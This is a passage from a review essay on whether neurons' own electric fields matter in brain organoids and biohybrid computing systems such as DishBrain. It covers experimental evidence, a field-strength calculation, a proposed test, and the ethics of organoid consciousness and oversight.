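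Supporters also cite brain stimulation as evidence. According to Hunt and MacIver, weak currents applied through the scalp can alter behaviour and cognition with fields of only 0.4–0.8 V/m. Ruffini and colleagues, some of whom work for a brain-stimulation company, calculate that the cortex's own fields can be about as strong as those from stimulation. But stimulation often lasts around 20 minutes and affects large areas of the brain, so it may gradually change the connections between neurons. Although its effects show that an imposed field can influence thinking, they don't show that normal thinking requires the brain's own field.

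The slice experiments don't directly support theories like McFadden's. Such theories require a field that encodes complex information, but the experiments found the strongest coupling during slow, regular rhythms. These theories would need evidence that the weaker, more complex fields of an awake brain affect its neurons, and that changing those fields changes experience.

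## Whether cultures and organoids keep such fields

The evidence that fields affect neurons comes mostly from slices of cortex and hippocampus, where long cells lie side by side. Biohybrid systems use tissue grown in a dish, and its cells may not line up this way. If they don't, the tissue's shared field could be much weaker than the brain's.

### Field potentials and bursts in organoids

Organoids produce local field potentials. In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022) recorded them from organoids about 3 mm across, with roughly a million cells each. They placed half-millimetre slices of six organoids on arrays of 26,400 electrodes and pushed a thin probe with 960 electrodes into three whole organoids.

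By about six months, the slices were firing in synchronized bursts. During the bursts, the slow voltage outside the cells rose and fell 4–8 times a second, a range called theta. In four organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons tended to fire at a particular point in this cycle, whereas about 5% would pass the statistical test by chance. Whole organoids also had synchronized bursts and neurons that fired in step with theta.

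These findings show that spikes and field potentials occur together, but not that the field affects the neurons, because synaptic input could cause both. The theta rhythm may also come partly from the analysis. Filtering any abrupt event to a narrow frequency range leaves a few cycles of oscillation in that range, and here the oscillation stayed aligned with the burst for only two or three cycles.

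Two drug experiments give some evidence of what synchronizes the cells. When Sharf and colleagues blocked the main synaptic receptors, spiking fell by 72% on average. When they blocked sodium channels as well, the field potentials disappeared. This experiment can't show whether organoids have waves that continue without working synapses, as the mouse hippocampus does, because blocking sodium channels stops nearly all spikes. Diazepam, a sedative, increased the share of strong correlations between neurons' spikes but made the theta potentials less correlated across the slices. If the theta field were the main thing synchronizing the spikes, both kinds of correlation would probably have changed in the same direction.

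Newer arrays cover much more of the tissue. Yokoi, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced neural activity mapping in brain organoids via field potential imaging*, used a chip with 236,880 electrodes and recorded activity from more than 46,000 of them. They tracked waves of slowly changing voltage across cortical organoids. The waves travelled faster when the team blocked inhibitory receptors and covered a smaller area when it blocked NMDA receptors. The spread of the waves therefore depends on synapses, though electric fields could still contribute.

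Neither study gives the field strength in mV/mm, and it can't be calculated from a voltage alone. Yokoi and colleagues counted an electrode as part of a wave if its signal reached 30 microvolts. The average field would be 0.03 mV/mm if a 30-microvolt signal faded to nothing over 1 mm, and 0.3 mV/mm if it did so over 0.1 mm.

No direct test of ephaptic coupling in a brain organoid appears in searches of PubMed and arXiv, and Küstner, Marx and colleagues (2025), in *Biotechnical Multiscale Engineering of Scaffolds for Stem Cell and Organoid Research*, still describe such a test as something organoids could make possible. They also describe an experiment in which Osaki and colleagues placed two organoids a few millimetres apart with a channel between them. The organoids' bursts became synchronized as axons grew through the channel. This suggests that axons can link organoids at a distance where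 fields have little effect, but it doesn't show whether fields couple cells within the same organoid.

### A test with one to four human neurons

*Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision* (Striebel, Habibey and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test in cultured neurons. The researchers placed up to four human neurons one by one in tiny wells above an electrode array. Channels 5 μm high guided the neurons' axons into a shared path, where the axons formed a bundle.

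Theory predicts that spikes travelling side by side slow one another down. As a spike moves along an axon, current flows forward inside the axon and returns through the fluid outside. If N axons carry spikes together, their return currents share the same fluid. In a simple cable model,

speed ∝ 1 / √(r<sub>in</sub> + N r<sub>out</sub>)

where r<sub>in</sub> is the resistance per unit length inside one axon and r<sub>out</sub> is that of the fluid in the channel.

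The spikes behaved as predicted. They travelled more slowly in circuits with several neurons than in those with one, and more slowly where the axons were bundled than where they ran separately. In some circuits, neurons died over the following weeks and the spikes of the surviving neurons sped up. Neither drugs that blocked excitatory synapses nor a drug that blocked gap junctions significantly changed the speed. Circuits with more neurons also had more synchronized bursts and responded more strongly to electrical stimulation.

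The main alternative explanation is that the spikes release ions, which build up in the channel and slow later spikes. Striebel and colleagues think this is unlikely, because four axons fill only about 2% of the channel and ions can diffuse away through the fluid in the rest. But that fluid also carries the return current, which weakens ephaptic coupling. If the fluid inside the axons conducts as well as the fluid outside, r<sub>out</sub> is only about 0.5% of r<sub>in</sub>. Going from one axon to four would then slow the spikes by less than 1%, probably too little to detect in the 160 spikes the team compared.

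The coupling could be stronger if only a thin film of fluid separated the bundled axons, but ions would also take longer to leave such a narrow space. Striebel and colleagues cite another study, in which adding axons to a channel didn't slow conduction, as evidence against a build-up of ions. However, that result is also hard to reconcile with ephaptic slowing. They acknowledge that future channel designs should separate the two effects more directly.

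Even if ephaptic coupling caused the slowing, the result wouldn't apply directly to a culture like DishBrain. Jæger and Tveito expect ephaptic effects to be strongest where the fluid outside cells is tightly confined, which is where voltages are hardest to measure. Striebel and colleagues built such a space, but a flat culture usually has a deep layer of fluid above it. The circuits in the Striebel study also had no task to perform.

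### What sets the strength of the field

In both a dish and a brain, a strong field requires many parallel cells that are active at the same time. The field is weaker in fluid that conducts well, and far from a cell it falls with the cube of the distance. In Jæger and Tveito's model, how strongly two Purkinje neurons synchronized through their fields depended on the distance between them and the conductivity of the fluid.

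Flat cultures do badly on alignment and conductivity. Their dendrites spread in many directions, and the growth medium above them carries current away. The medium is about as salty as the fluid around the brain, for which Ruffini and colleagues use a conductivity of 1.79 siemens per metre, compared with 0.40 for grey matter. The same current therefore produces a field in such fluid less than a quarter as strong as in grey matter. The chip's insulating surface partly makes up for this by keeping current from flowing downwards.

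Organoids have more cells in three dimensions, but their cells may not stay in order. *Inkjet-Printed 3D Sensor Arrays with FIB-Induced Electrode Refinement for Low-Noise Amperometric Recordings* reports that cortical organoids formed layers that became less distinct as the tissue developed, with neurons spread more uniformly by 24 months. This suggests weaker alignment than in the cortex, though the cells could still point the same way without clear layers. Sharf and colleagues also found axons running in similar directions in some regions.

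### A calculation for a one-millimetre sphere

The following calculation, an original illustration and not a published estimate, shows why alignment matters. Suppose a sphere of tissue 1 mm across contains 100,000 cells, all active at once. In this model, a current I leaves each cell at one point and re-enters it a distance d away, so the cell's dipole moment is p = Id.

First suppose that all the cells are parallel. Their sources fill one ball, and their sinks fill an equal ball shifted by d. If the sources supply a current s per unit volume, the current crossing a surface at distance r from the centre is (4/3)πr³s. Dividing this by the surface's area, 4πr², and by the conductivity gives the field

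E = sr / (3σ)

The sinks produce the same kind of field with the opposite sign, centred a distance d away. Where the two balls overlap, the fields combine to give a uniform field of strength sd / (3σ). With N cells in a volume V, s is NI/V, so

E = Np / (3σV)

The value of p is assumed rather than measured. It is 0.2 picoampere-metres (pA·m), which is one nanoampere flowing between points 200 μm apart, as in the earlier example of two neurons. The conductivity is assumed to be 0.3 siemens per metre both inside and outside the sphere, somewhat below Ruffini and colleagues' value for grey matter. With a volume of 0.52 cubic millimetres, the field is about 42 mV/mm.

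If the cells point in random directions, most of their dipole moments cancel, and the total is typically √N × p instead of Np. This reduces the average field over the sphere by a factor of √100,000, or about 316, to 0.13 mV/mm.

Both figures unrealistically assume perfect synchrony. Ruffini and colleagues cite measured dipole moments of 0.16–0.77 nA·m per square millimetre of human cortex. At 0.2 pA·m per active cell, that corresponds to about 800–3,850 synchronised cells beneath each square millimetre, a small fraction of the neurons there. Because the cortex is about 2.5 mm thick, the density of synchronised cells is much lower than the first calculation assumes.

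| Cells in the sphere | Average field |
|---|---|
| All active, parallel | 42 mV/mm |
| 5% active, parallel | 2.1 mV/mm |
| Parallel, with the dipole density measured in cortex | 0.07–0.34 mV/mm |
| All active, random directions | 0.13 mV/mm |
| 5% active, random directions | 0.03 mV/mm |

Ruffini and colleagues estimate that the weakest fields that affect neural circuits are roughly 0.1 mV/mm. With 5% of cells active, the field in the parallel tissue would be well above this level, and the field in the randomly oriented tissue would be below it. A field of 2.1 mV/mm would change the membrane voltage by about 0.2–0.4 mV, and a field of 0.03 mV/mm by at most 0.006 mV, according to their estimate of neurons' sensitivity given earlier.

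The number of cells is also generous. Sharf and colleagues' organoids had a million cells in a sphere 3 mm across. At that density, a sphere 1 mm across would have about 37,000 cells, not all of them neurons. Larger organoids have more cells, but oxygen and nutrients reach only about 300 μm into the tissue, according to Küstner and colleagues.

The fluid outside the sphere matters as well. If it has a different conductivity from the tissue, the formula for parallel cells becomes

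E = Np / [V(σ<sub>in</sub> + 2σ<sub>out</sub>)]

If the surrounding liquid has a conductivity of 1.79 siemens per metre, the field falls from 42 mV/mm to about 10 mV/mm. FinalSpark's organoids would lose less of their field this way because they sit at the boundary between liquid and air, and air doesn't conduct.

An average can also hide strong local fields. If all the cells are active in random directions, sources and sinks more than 10 μm away produce an estimated combined field of about 6 mV/mm at a typical point. But this field changes direction over short distances, so it pushes neighbouring cells different ways and wouldn't synchronize the whole tissue.

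A shell of cells that all point outwards is a more orderly exception. Their dipole moments cancel across the whole organoid, so the average field is zero, but neighbouring cells are nearly parallel, so the field within the shell can be strong. Researchers therefore need to measure an organoid's field at many points in three dimensions to find out how strong it is.

### The tissue's own field and the electrodes' field

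In biohybrid systems, the electrodes that stimulate the cells also produce fields, which can be much stronger than the tissue's own. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) stimulated organoids through a line of electrodes with pulses of nominally 100 microamperes. If that current spread from a single point through fluid with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the field would be about 27 mV/mm at a distance of 1 mm. That is more than five times the usual upper limit in a living brain, though each phase of the pulse lasted only 0.4 milliseconds.

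Each pulse set off a burst across the organoid. Electrodes far from the stimulation recorded it at almost the same time as nearby ones, with no measurable wave spreading outwards. Nadimi and colleagues consider this consistent with dense connections between the neurons. The pulse may also have stimulated many distant cells directly. Neither explanation involves the organoid's own field, although a response without a delay might suggest one.

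Some experiments apply fields that resemble the tissue's own. Ruffini and colleagues describe work by Fröhlich and McCormick, who recorded fields from brain slices and then applied similar ones. The applied fields affected the network above a threshold of about 0.5 mV/mm. Like the earlier experiments with applied fields, this shows that neurons can respond to such a field, but not that the tissue relies on its own.

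### What the decoders discard

Most of the systems described earlier, including DishBrain, Brainoware and the pole-balancing organoids, read only spikes. On commercial platforms, whoever writes the software largely decides which signals to use, but the Braille and Doom demonstrations both used spikes.

Processing often removes the slow potentials before the signal reaches the decoder. Nadimi and colleagues, who studied organoids without giving them a task, describe filtering that kept only frequencies between 300 and 6,000 cycles per second. This removes theta and most of the rest of the local field potential. But the electrodes can pick up slow signals, as Sharf and colleagues' recordings show.

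Even if the tissue's field affected the spikes, the decoder might miss the effect, because weak fields mainly change spike timing. DishBrain's software counted spikes every 10 milliseconds, so a spike shifted by 2 milliseconds would have a one in five chance of moving into a different count. The Braille classifier used a window of half a second, so if it only counted spikes, it would miss almost all such shifts. Small changes in timing could still affect later spikes through the synapses, and the decoder might detect those effects.

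Some systems do use field potentials. Küstner and colleagues describe earlier experiments with flat cultures in which a computer classified the potentials and returned the result as electrical stimulation, for example to control a simple robot. They propose a similar closed loop for organoids. A decoder that uses field potentials might perform better than one that uses only spikes, but that wouldn't show that the neurons respond to their own field, because the software could be getting extra information about synaptic activity.

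### The missing experiment

To test whether a field contributes to biohybrid computing, researchers would have to change the field while the tissue performed a task and keep everything else as constant as possible. The pole-balancing task would be a good starting point because organoids trained on it lost their improvement during each 45-minute rest, so the same organoid could go through every condition in random order. The researchers would have to fix the choice of training signals in advance, or the software could learn to compensate for the change in the field.

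To remove a shared field, researchers would first have to choose tissue that has a measurable one. Küstner and colleagues want to grow rows of parallel neurons on plastic supports with built-in electrodes, and these rows might produce such a field. Organoids with randomly oriented neurons could serve as a comparison, because they should have little shared field to remove.

Sensors would then measure the slow field during the task, and electrodes outside the tissue would apply an opposite one, as Durand's laboratory did with hippocampal slices. Each training cycle would use one of four conditions:

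- The electrodes apply no extra current.
- The electrodes cancel the tissue's field as it changes.
- The electrodes replay the cancelling current from an earlier cycle. The tissue receives the same amount of current, but it no longer matches the field at that moment.
- The electrodes strengthen the field by applying a copy of it in the same direction.

The third condition is the most important control. If performance fell equally in the second and third conditions, the extra current would probably be disturbing the cells in some way other than by cancelling the field. If performance fell much more when the current cancelled the field, the field would be the better explanation.

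The researchers would also have to check that the synapses and firing rates had stayed about the same. Brief test pulses before and after each cycle could measure how strongly one group of neurons drives another, and ion-sensitive electrodes could detect any build-up of potassium. If cancelling the field changed the average firing rate, a small steady current might restore it. This current would have its own effects, so the replay condition would need the same current. Blocking the synapses would isolate the field better but would probably stop the organoid from doing the task.

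The decoder should preserve spike times to within about a millisecond, and the cancelling current should be slow enough for a filter to separate it from the spikes. Researchers should also limit how often they stimulate each organoid. In Nadimi and colleagues' study, two organoids that had already been through several sessions responded on about 10% of the array by day seven, while one receiving its first stimulation responded on about 93%. With so few organoids this is only suggestive, but a similar decline could be mistaken for an effect of cancelling the field.

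The experiment would need a lot of data. Suppose 45% of normal cycles are proficient, as in the best pole-balancing condition, and cancelling the field lowers this to 25%. The researchers would need about 90 cycles in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if cycles from the same organoid gave similar results. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more cycles.

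If cancelling the field reduced performance in parallel tissue but not in randomly oriented tissue, and the replayed current had little effect in either, that would be good evidence that the device computes partly with its field. If performance didn't change even though the sensors confirmed the field was cancelled, engineers could probably leave the field out of a simulation of that device doing that task.

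## What the positions imply for moral status

Kagan and colleagues put "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper, but their definition only requires a system to be "responsive to sensory impressions". A system could meet that definition without feeling anything, though a reader could easily take the title to mean that the neurons felt something.

In March 2023, *Neuron* published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), an objection with 30 signatories. The response challenged the original paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour, and argued that other scientists had good reason to react badly to it.

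Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied in the same issue that they had meant "sentience" as a deflationary technical term, like "surprise" and "belief" in the free energy principle. They denied overselling the result but accepted that they had left out some earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

The technical definition of sentience picks out the wrong things for moral purposes. The hydrogel that improved at Pong also responded to stimulation and changed internally, but few people would worry about its feelings. A dreaming person responds to very little but may be terrified. In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) themselves point to blindsight, in which people act on visual information while reporting that they saw nothing. Moral status usually depends on felt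 experience, so calling DishBrain sentient in this sense doesn't give anyone a reason to protect it.

### Does consciousness need a past with a body?

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, argue that organoids with no sensory input and no motor output aren't plausible candidates for consciousness. They mainly argue that only a brain with a history of embodiment has a real chance of being conscious. They think this holds even if conscious states are simply brain states, because most brain states aren't conscious. For example, the brain remains active during seizures and dreamless sleep without being conscious. To find out which states are conscious, researchers have to start with brains they know to be conscious, and every one of those developed in a body and interacted with the world.

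This resembles the weak inference from "every known conscious system is alive", but Croxford and Bayne add evidence from development. The body and senses help determine which connections a growing brain keeps. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of 10 never see shapes normally, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults recover their sight as soon as the cataracts are removed. But the first group do see something after surgery, so the example shows that missing early input impairs a kind of experience, not that it prevents experience.

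They also argue that conscious states are representations, and that nothing in an isolated organoid represents anything. Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach is a word only if someone reads it. Similarly, a pattern of spikes represents something only if another part of the system uses it as a representation.

Four years earlier, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini defined an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that sensory input doesn't shape and movement can't express. Some illnesses come close to this. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can lose all movement and so much sensation that they appear brain-dead. Some later recalled having been vividly conscious.

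Croxford and Bayne can accept such cases, because those patients' brains had a long history with a body. They can also accept a brain kept functioning outside the skull and a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy, for the same reason. These are two of the three possible islands of awareness that Bayne and colleagues discuss. The third, an organoid, has no such history.

When researchers cut a 10 by 6 mm slab of cortex off from the rest of the brain, it became active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds. A larger slab, 30 by 20 mm, settled into a rhythm of about one cycle a second, like that of dreamless sleep. Isolated cortex therefore seems to drift towards a state that people don't usually associate with experience, perhaps because it no longer receives input from the thalamus and the brain's arousal systems.

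Electrodes might supply that input. Bayne and colleagues point out that this would help only if the arousal systems merely trigger consciousness, as either lightning or a cigarette can start a forest fire. If those systems are instead part of consciousness itself, a piece of cortex would lack something essential no matter how much stimulation it received.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch looks for evidence of consciousness in structures beneath the cortex. As Croxford and Bayne describe it, Birch and Heather Browning argue that if Björn Merker's midbrain theory of consciousness is right, a working midbrain organoid would justify reasonable suspicion that it is conscious. Croxford and Bayne reply that for Merker the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings, and an isolated organoid has neither. Birch's later rule for organoids is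 stricter and requires a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces a sleep-wake cycle. On either criterion, a small piece of midbrain or brainstem tissue could matter more than a much larger piece of cortex. Most field theories would probably give more weight to the cortex, because it has the long parallel cells that make strong fields.

Croxford and Bayne set aside organoids with sensory and motor connections, so their argument doesn't cover DishBrain or the pole-balancing organoids. A closed loop answers the point about representation better than the point about embodiment. If cells in the motor regions respond differently depending on whether the ball is high or low, one part of the culture is using information from another. But eight electrodes and a paddle are a very limited substitute for a body, and a culture that starts over in every session hardly builds up a history.

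### Games, waves and complexity

Skill at a task is poor evidence of experience because many simple things have it. The Oxford Uehiro blog gives the example of slime mould, a single-celled organism that found food by recreating the transport networks of real cities in miniature. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described DishBrain's behaviour as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Failure at a task is also poor evidence that experience is absent, since a conscious patient who can't move would fail at Pong.

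Brain-like waves seem more relevant. In one well-known study, cortical organoids went quiet and then produced large synchronized waves, as the brains of preterm infants do. Croxford and Bayne doubt that this pattern has much to do with consciousness. It may be a general feature of developing tissue that later makes thought possible, and the organoids that produced it were simple and modelled only the cortex. Nobody knows whether preterm infants are conscious while their brains produce the pattern, so even a perfect match would do little to settle whether the organoids are conscious.

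The most promising measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which doesn't require the subject to understand or do anything. Researchers stimulate a person's cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the response with EEG. They turn the recording into a grid of L entries, with a 1 wherever the response was clearly above its usual level and a 0 everywhere else. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns in the grid, c, and the index is

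PCI = c log₂L / (L × H)

where H is the entropy of the entries, which corrects for how many of them are 1s. The index is low if the response stays in one place or if every area responds in the same way, because such grids compress easily. It is high if many areas respond, each differently. In people, high scores go with being awake or dreaming and low scores with deep sleep and most anaesthesia.

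A version for organoids is technically possible, but its scores would be hard to interpret. The University of Liège letter *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* describes Bayne and colleagues as proposing measures of this kind to test for islands of awareness. Researchers set the threshold for people by testing some who could report whether they were conscious, and no organoid can do that. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, add that even human infants score differently from adults. Kagan and colleagues compare the measure to poking an ant nest, where the ants' response would be complex even though the nest as a whole might not be conscious. Some of the organoids described earlier responded to each pulse with a burst almost everywhere at once. That pattern would probably compress well and so score low, but the low score might reflect the strength of the pulse more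 than the state of the tissue.

Another approach is to apply existing theories of consciousness. Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, compared DishBrain with four of them. Global workspace theory requires information to reach many specialised systems, including long-term memory, which DishBrain lacks. Recurrent processing theory requires signals to pass back and forth between levels of the cortex, and a flat culture has no such levels. Higher-order theories require some awareness of one's own mental states. They found that DishBrain could be conscious only under integrated information theory, which holds that any system is conscious to some degree if its parts together carry information that they don't carry separately. The amount of this information is written as Φ.

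Montoya and Montoya infer that the culture's Φ is above zero and probably high from its firing rates and its improvement at the game, but neither kind of evidence measures Φ. A thousand unconnected neurons could fire just as fast with no integration, and a system can improve with very little. The culture's connections probably do make its Φ greater than zero, but on this theory the same is true of many systems that nobody thinks of protecting.

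### Three positions, four systems

The three positions on the field gap differ most on machines. In the table, "candidate" means only that a position doesn't rule the system out.

| System | Only living tissue will do | A non-living device could produce the right field | Causal organisation is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat culture | Candidate if living cells are enough, but not if the whole must maintain itself | Weak candidate, because unaligned cells make little shared field | Weak candidate, because its network is small and simple |
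| Organoid | The same, with more brain-like structure | Depends on how well its cells line up and fire together | Depends on the circuits that form |
| Inorganic chip with a brain-like field | Ruled out | Candidate, if the field has the properties the theory requires | Candidate only if its organisation is right, with or without the field |
| Digital model of an organoid | Ruled out | Ruled out, because it only calculates the field | As good a candidate as the organoid, if it has enough detail and suitable hardware |

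A functionalist may therefore have to consider whether it is wrong to delete a good enough model of an organoid. On the other two positions, the model has no moral status, so deleting it raises no such concern. Someone unsure which position is right has a reason to be more careful with the organoid than with the model, since only the strictest version of biological naturalism denies the organoid moral status.

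No entry in the table means that a system has moral status. Even on a field theory, the tissue has to have the right kind of field, the field has to produce experience, and the experience has to matter to whoever has it. As a hypothetical example, if there is a 50% chance that the tissue has the right field, a 10% chance that such a field produces experience, and a 50% chance that the experience could be pleasant or unpleasant, the chance of all three is 2.5%. Finding a strong field would raise only the first of those three estimates.

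*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, an article on the legal issues, distinguishes sensory experience from experience that feels good or bad, and both from more developed thought. An organoid might have a faint experience of flickering that feels neither good nor bad. If only good and bad experiences affect how well something's life goes, nothing anyone did to such an organoid would make its life better or worse. Some philosophers think consciousness is valuable in itself, in which case the experience would have some value. But even they would find it hard to say what we owe the organoid, beyond perhaps not destroying it.

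### The tissue, or the tissue and the software?

It isn't obvious which part of a biohybrid system would have experiences, if any did. Candidates include the culture alone and the culture, chip, decoder and game together.

On most versions of the first two positions, the conscious part of the system would be the tissue, because the software isn't alive and doesn't contribute to the tissue's field in the right way. Integrated information theory gives a similar answer for a different reason. As Montoya and Montoya explain, the conscious part of a system is a set of elements that doesn't belong to any larger set with a higher Φ. The neurons in DishBrain are densely connected to one another but reach the computer only through eight stimulation sites and a few summed firing rates, so the conscious part would most likely be the neurons, or some group of them.

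Functionalists have a harder time deciding whether to count the computer as part of the system, because the organisation they care about could include it. In reservoir computing, the readout sends nothing back to the tissue, so there is little reason to include it. In a closed loop, the tissue and the computer influence each other, but that can't be enough to make them one system, since a person playing Pong also forms a loop with the console and nobody concludes that the console is part of the person. The deciding factor is probably how closely the parts depend on each other, and by that standard DishBrain's computer looks more like a console than another region of the brain.

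The pole-balancing system is a harder case because the software and the tissue do different things. The software records which training signals worked and counts a longer balancing time as success. The tissue has no evident stake in the pole. Keith Hengen, a biologist outside the team, remarked in UC Santa Cruz's announcement that the organoids had no body to sustain and no goals to pursue. Only the software has something like a goal, and few people would credit such a short program with feelings, though the tissue might conceivably have them. Keeping the pole up may therefore improve the system's score without benefiting anyone.

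Chinaia and Lavazza (2022) argue that if a human brain organoid is sentient, a hybrid made from it has the same moral status or a higher one, as long as the organoid keeps its key features. The same status makes sense if the tissue is the subject, because connecting it to a computer doesn't remove its experiences. A higher status would require a further argument that the electronics add to what the tissue can experience or want. The number of possible subjects also depends on where the boundary of a subject lies. If each culture counts separately, a rack of 20 units would hold 20 possible subjects, even if one program ran all of them.

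### Could random pulses be unpleasant?

DishBrain's makers used random pulses as a penalty because they expected the cultures to change in ways that avoided them. Animals usually find stimuli that work this way unpleasant. Milford and colleagues ask whether the cultures could too, and they use the makers' own theory to answer.

Feelings aren't part of the free energy principle itself, but Mark Solms, who has worked on the idea with Friston, proposes that moving away from the state a body needs feels bad and returning to it feels good. If prediction errors generally feel bad, a culture given random pulses might feel what Solms calls "unpleasure". Milford and colleagues doubt that a million neurons are complex enough for this, but they think a more advanced version might be.

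Milford and colleagues then consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself that makes the experience seem its own, be in a state that goes against its preferences, and be unable to distance itself from that state. They find it unclear whether DishBrain meets these conditions. To support the idea that it has a self-model, they suggest that self-models help organisms adapt and that DishBrain adapts, but this argument is weak because bacteria adapt too.

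Solms's idea also fits DishBrain less well than it first appears. It concerns bodily needs, and the random pulses didn't threaten anything the cells needed. Silence also disordered the cultures' activity more than random pulses did, but improved their play less. If disorder measured displeasure, silence should have been the more unpleasant penalty and presumably the more effective one. The ordinary explanation, that random pulses disrupt the connections behind a miss, involves no displeasure.

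Pain in the usual sense is unlikely because brain tissue has no pain receptors. However, *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* notes that the membranes around the brain do have them, and that these membranes might develop in an organoid. The article also mentions suffering from sensory deprivation. If that occurred, the harm would come from switching the game off rather than from running it.

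Better evidence would look more like the evidence for pain in animals. A hermit crab that gets an electric shock is less likely to leave a good shell than a poor one, so it seems to weigh the shock against something else it wants. To test a culture in a similar way, experimenters would need two outcomes that it reliably worked for or avoided. They could then see whether it gave up more of one as the other got worse. They could also check whether a culture that had learned to avoid random pulses in Pong would avoid them in a new game that required different activity. Finally, they could look for a predictable pattern of pulses that disrupts connections as much as the random one. If it trained the cultures equally well, that would suggest they weren't avoiding unpredictability itself.

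A simple program could pass any one of these tests, so no single test would be decisive. Passing several would be much stronger evidence than longer rallies, especially if the tissue also had the brainstem circuits that seem to matter for feelings in animals. Present cultures don't retain what they learn long enough for most of these tests to be run.

### Precaution, guidelines and practice

Laboratories have to decide how to treat organoids before anyone settles these questions. Croxford and Bayne would take precautions only when consciousness is a realistic possibility on assumptions that most experts share. Newborn babies and many animals meet this standard, but Croxford and Bayne think isolated organoids don't. Takuya Niikawa and colleagues instead want researchers to assume for now that existing organoids are conscious. Birch and Browning fall in between, since they expect precautions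 to become appropriate as organoids grow larger and more mature. A 2025 review, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, calls it premature to dismiss the concern about organoid consciousness.

Requiring broad agreement is a problem because experts on consciousness agree on so little. Croxford and Bayne cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories. Under their rule, a theory that only a sizeable minority accepts could never justify even a minor precaution. It seems more sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome precautions. Using the weakest stimulation that still works places almost no burden on a laboratory, while a ban could end useful medical research.

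Kagan and colleagues argue that restrictions without evidence of consciousness would slow medical research and leave more animals in laboratories. They compare the most complex organoids with arthropods, such as insects and crabs, which get little legal protection in most countries. That comparison may not support their case for long, because British law has recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2022. Until there is more agreement, Milford and colleagues want strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses of such systems and the length of experiments.

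*Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that evidence of consciousness wouldn't settle what the rules should be. Rats are almost certainly conscious, and researchers are still allowed to use them under certain conditions.

Current guidelines place few requirements on this research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2021 guidelines don't require specialised review for brain organoids, because the society saw no evidence that organoids were conscious or could feel pain. The society does tell researchers to watch for new ethical issues as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. The guidelines also don't settle what donors have agreed to. Many laboratories use existing stem cell lines, whose donors gave broad permission but may not have imagined that their cells would be used to play a video game.

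In November 2025, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely and the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, partly to discuss whether the field needs an oversight body, who would run it and who would pay for it. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Greely thought most participants liked the idea of "something looking at this field", but he saw no obvious consensus on what that should be or what "looking at" meant.

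The companies that sell access to living neurons therefore have considerable freedom. DishBrain's developers had approval under Australia's ordinary rules for research on humans and animals. The 2022 commentary, two of whose four authors worked for Cortical Labs, called for best-practice guidelines and warned against early restrictions, but its recommendations do not bind the company or its customers. A year before the commentary, Cortical Labs had written in a blog post, which Milford and colleagues quote, that "we don't know what we're making", an admission that is hard to reconcile with confidence that precautions are unnecessary.

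The argument about sparing animals is also much weaker for computing than for medicine. Organoids may replace mice in drug tests, but in computing they replace chips. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the pole-balancing project, makes a similar distinction. His team used mouse cells and wants to understand the brain and treat its diseases. In UC Santa Cruz's announcement, he said the aim was not to replace robotic controllers and other computers with lab-grown animal brain tissue, which would raise "serious ethical issues, especially if human brain organoids were used".
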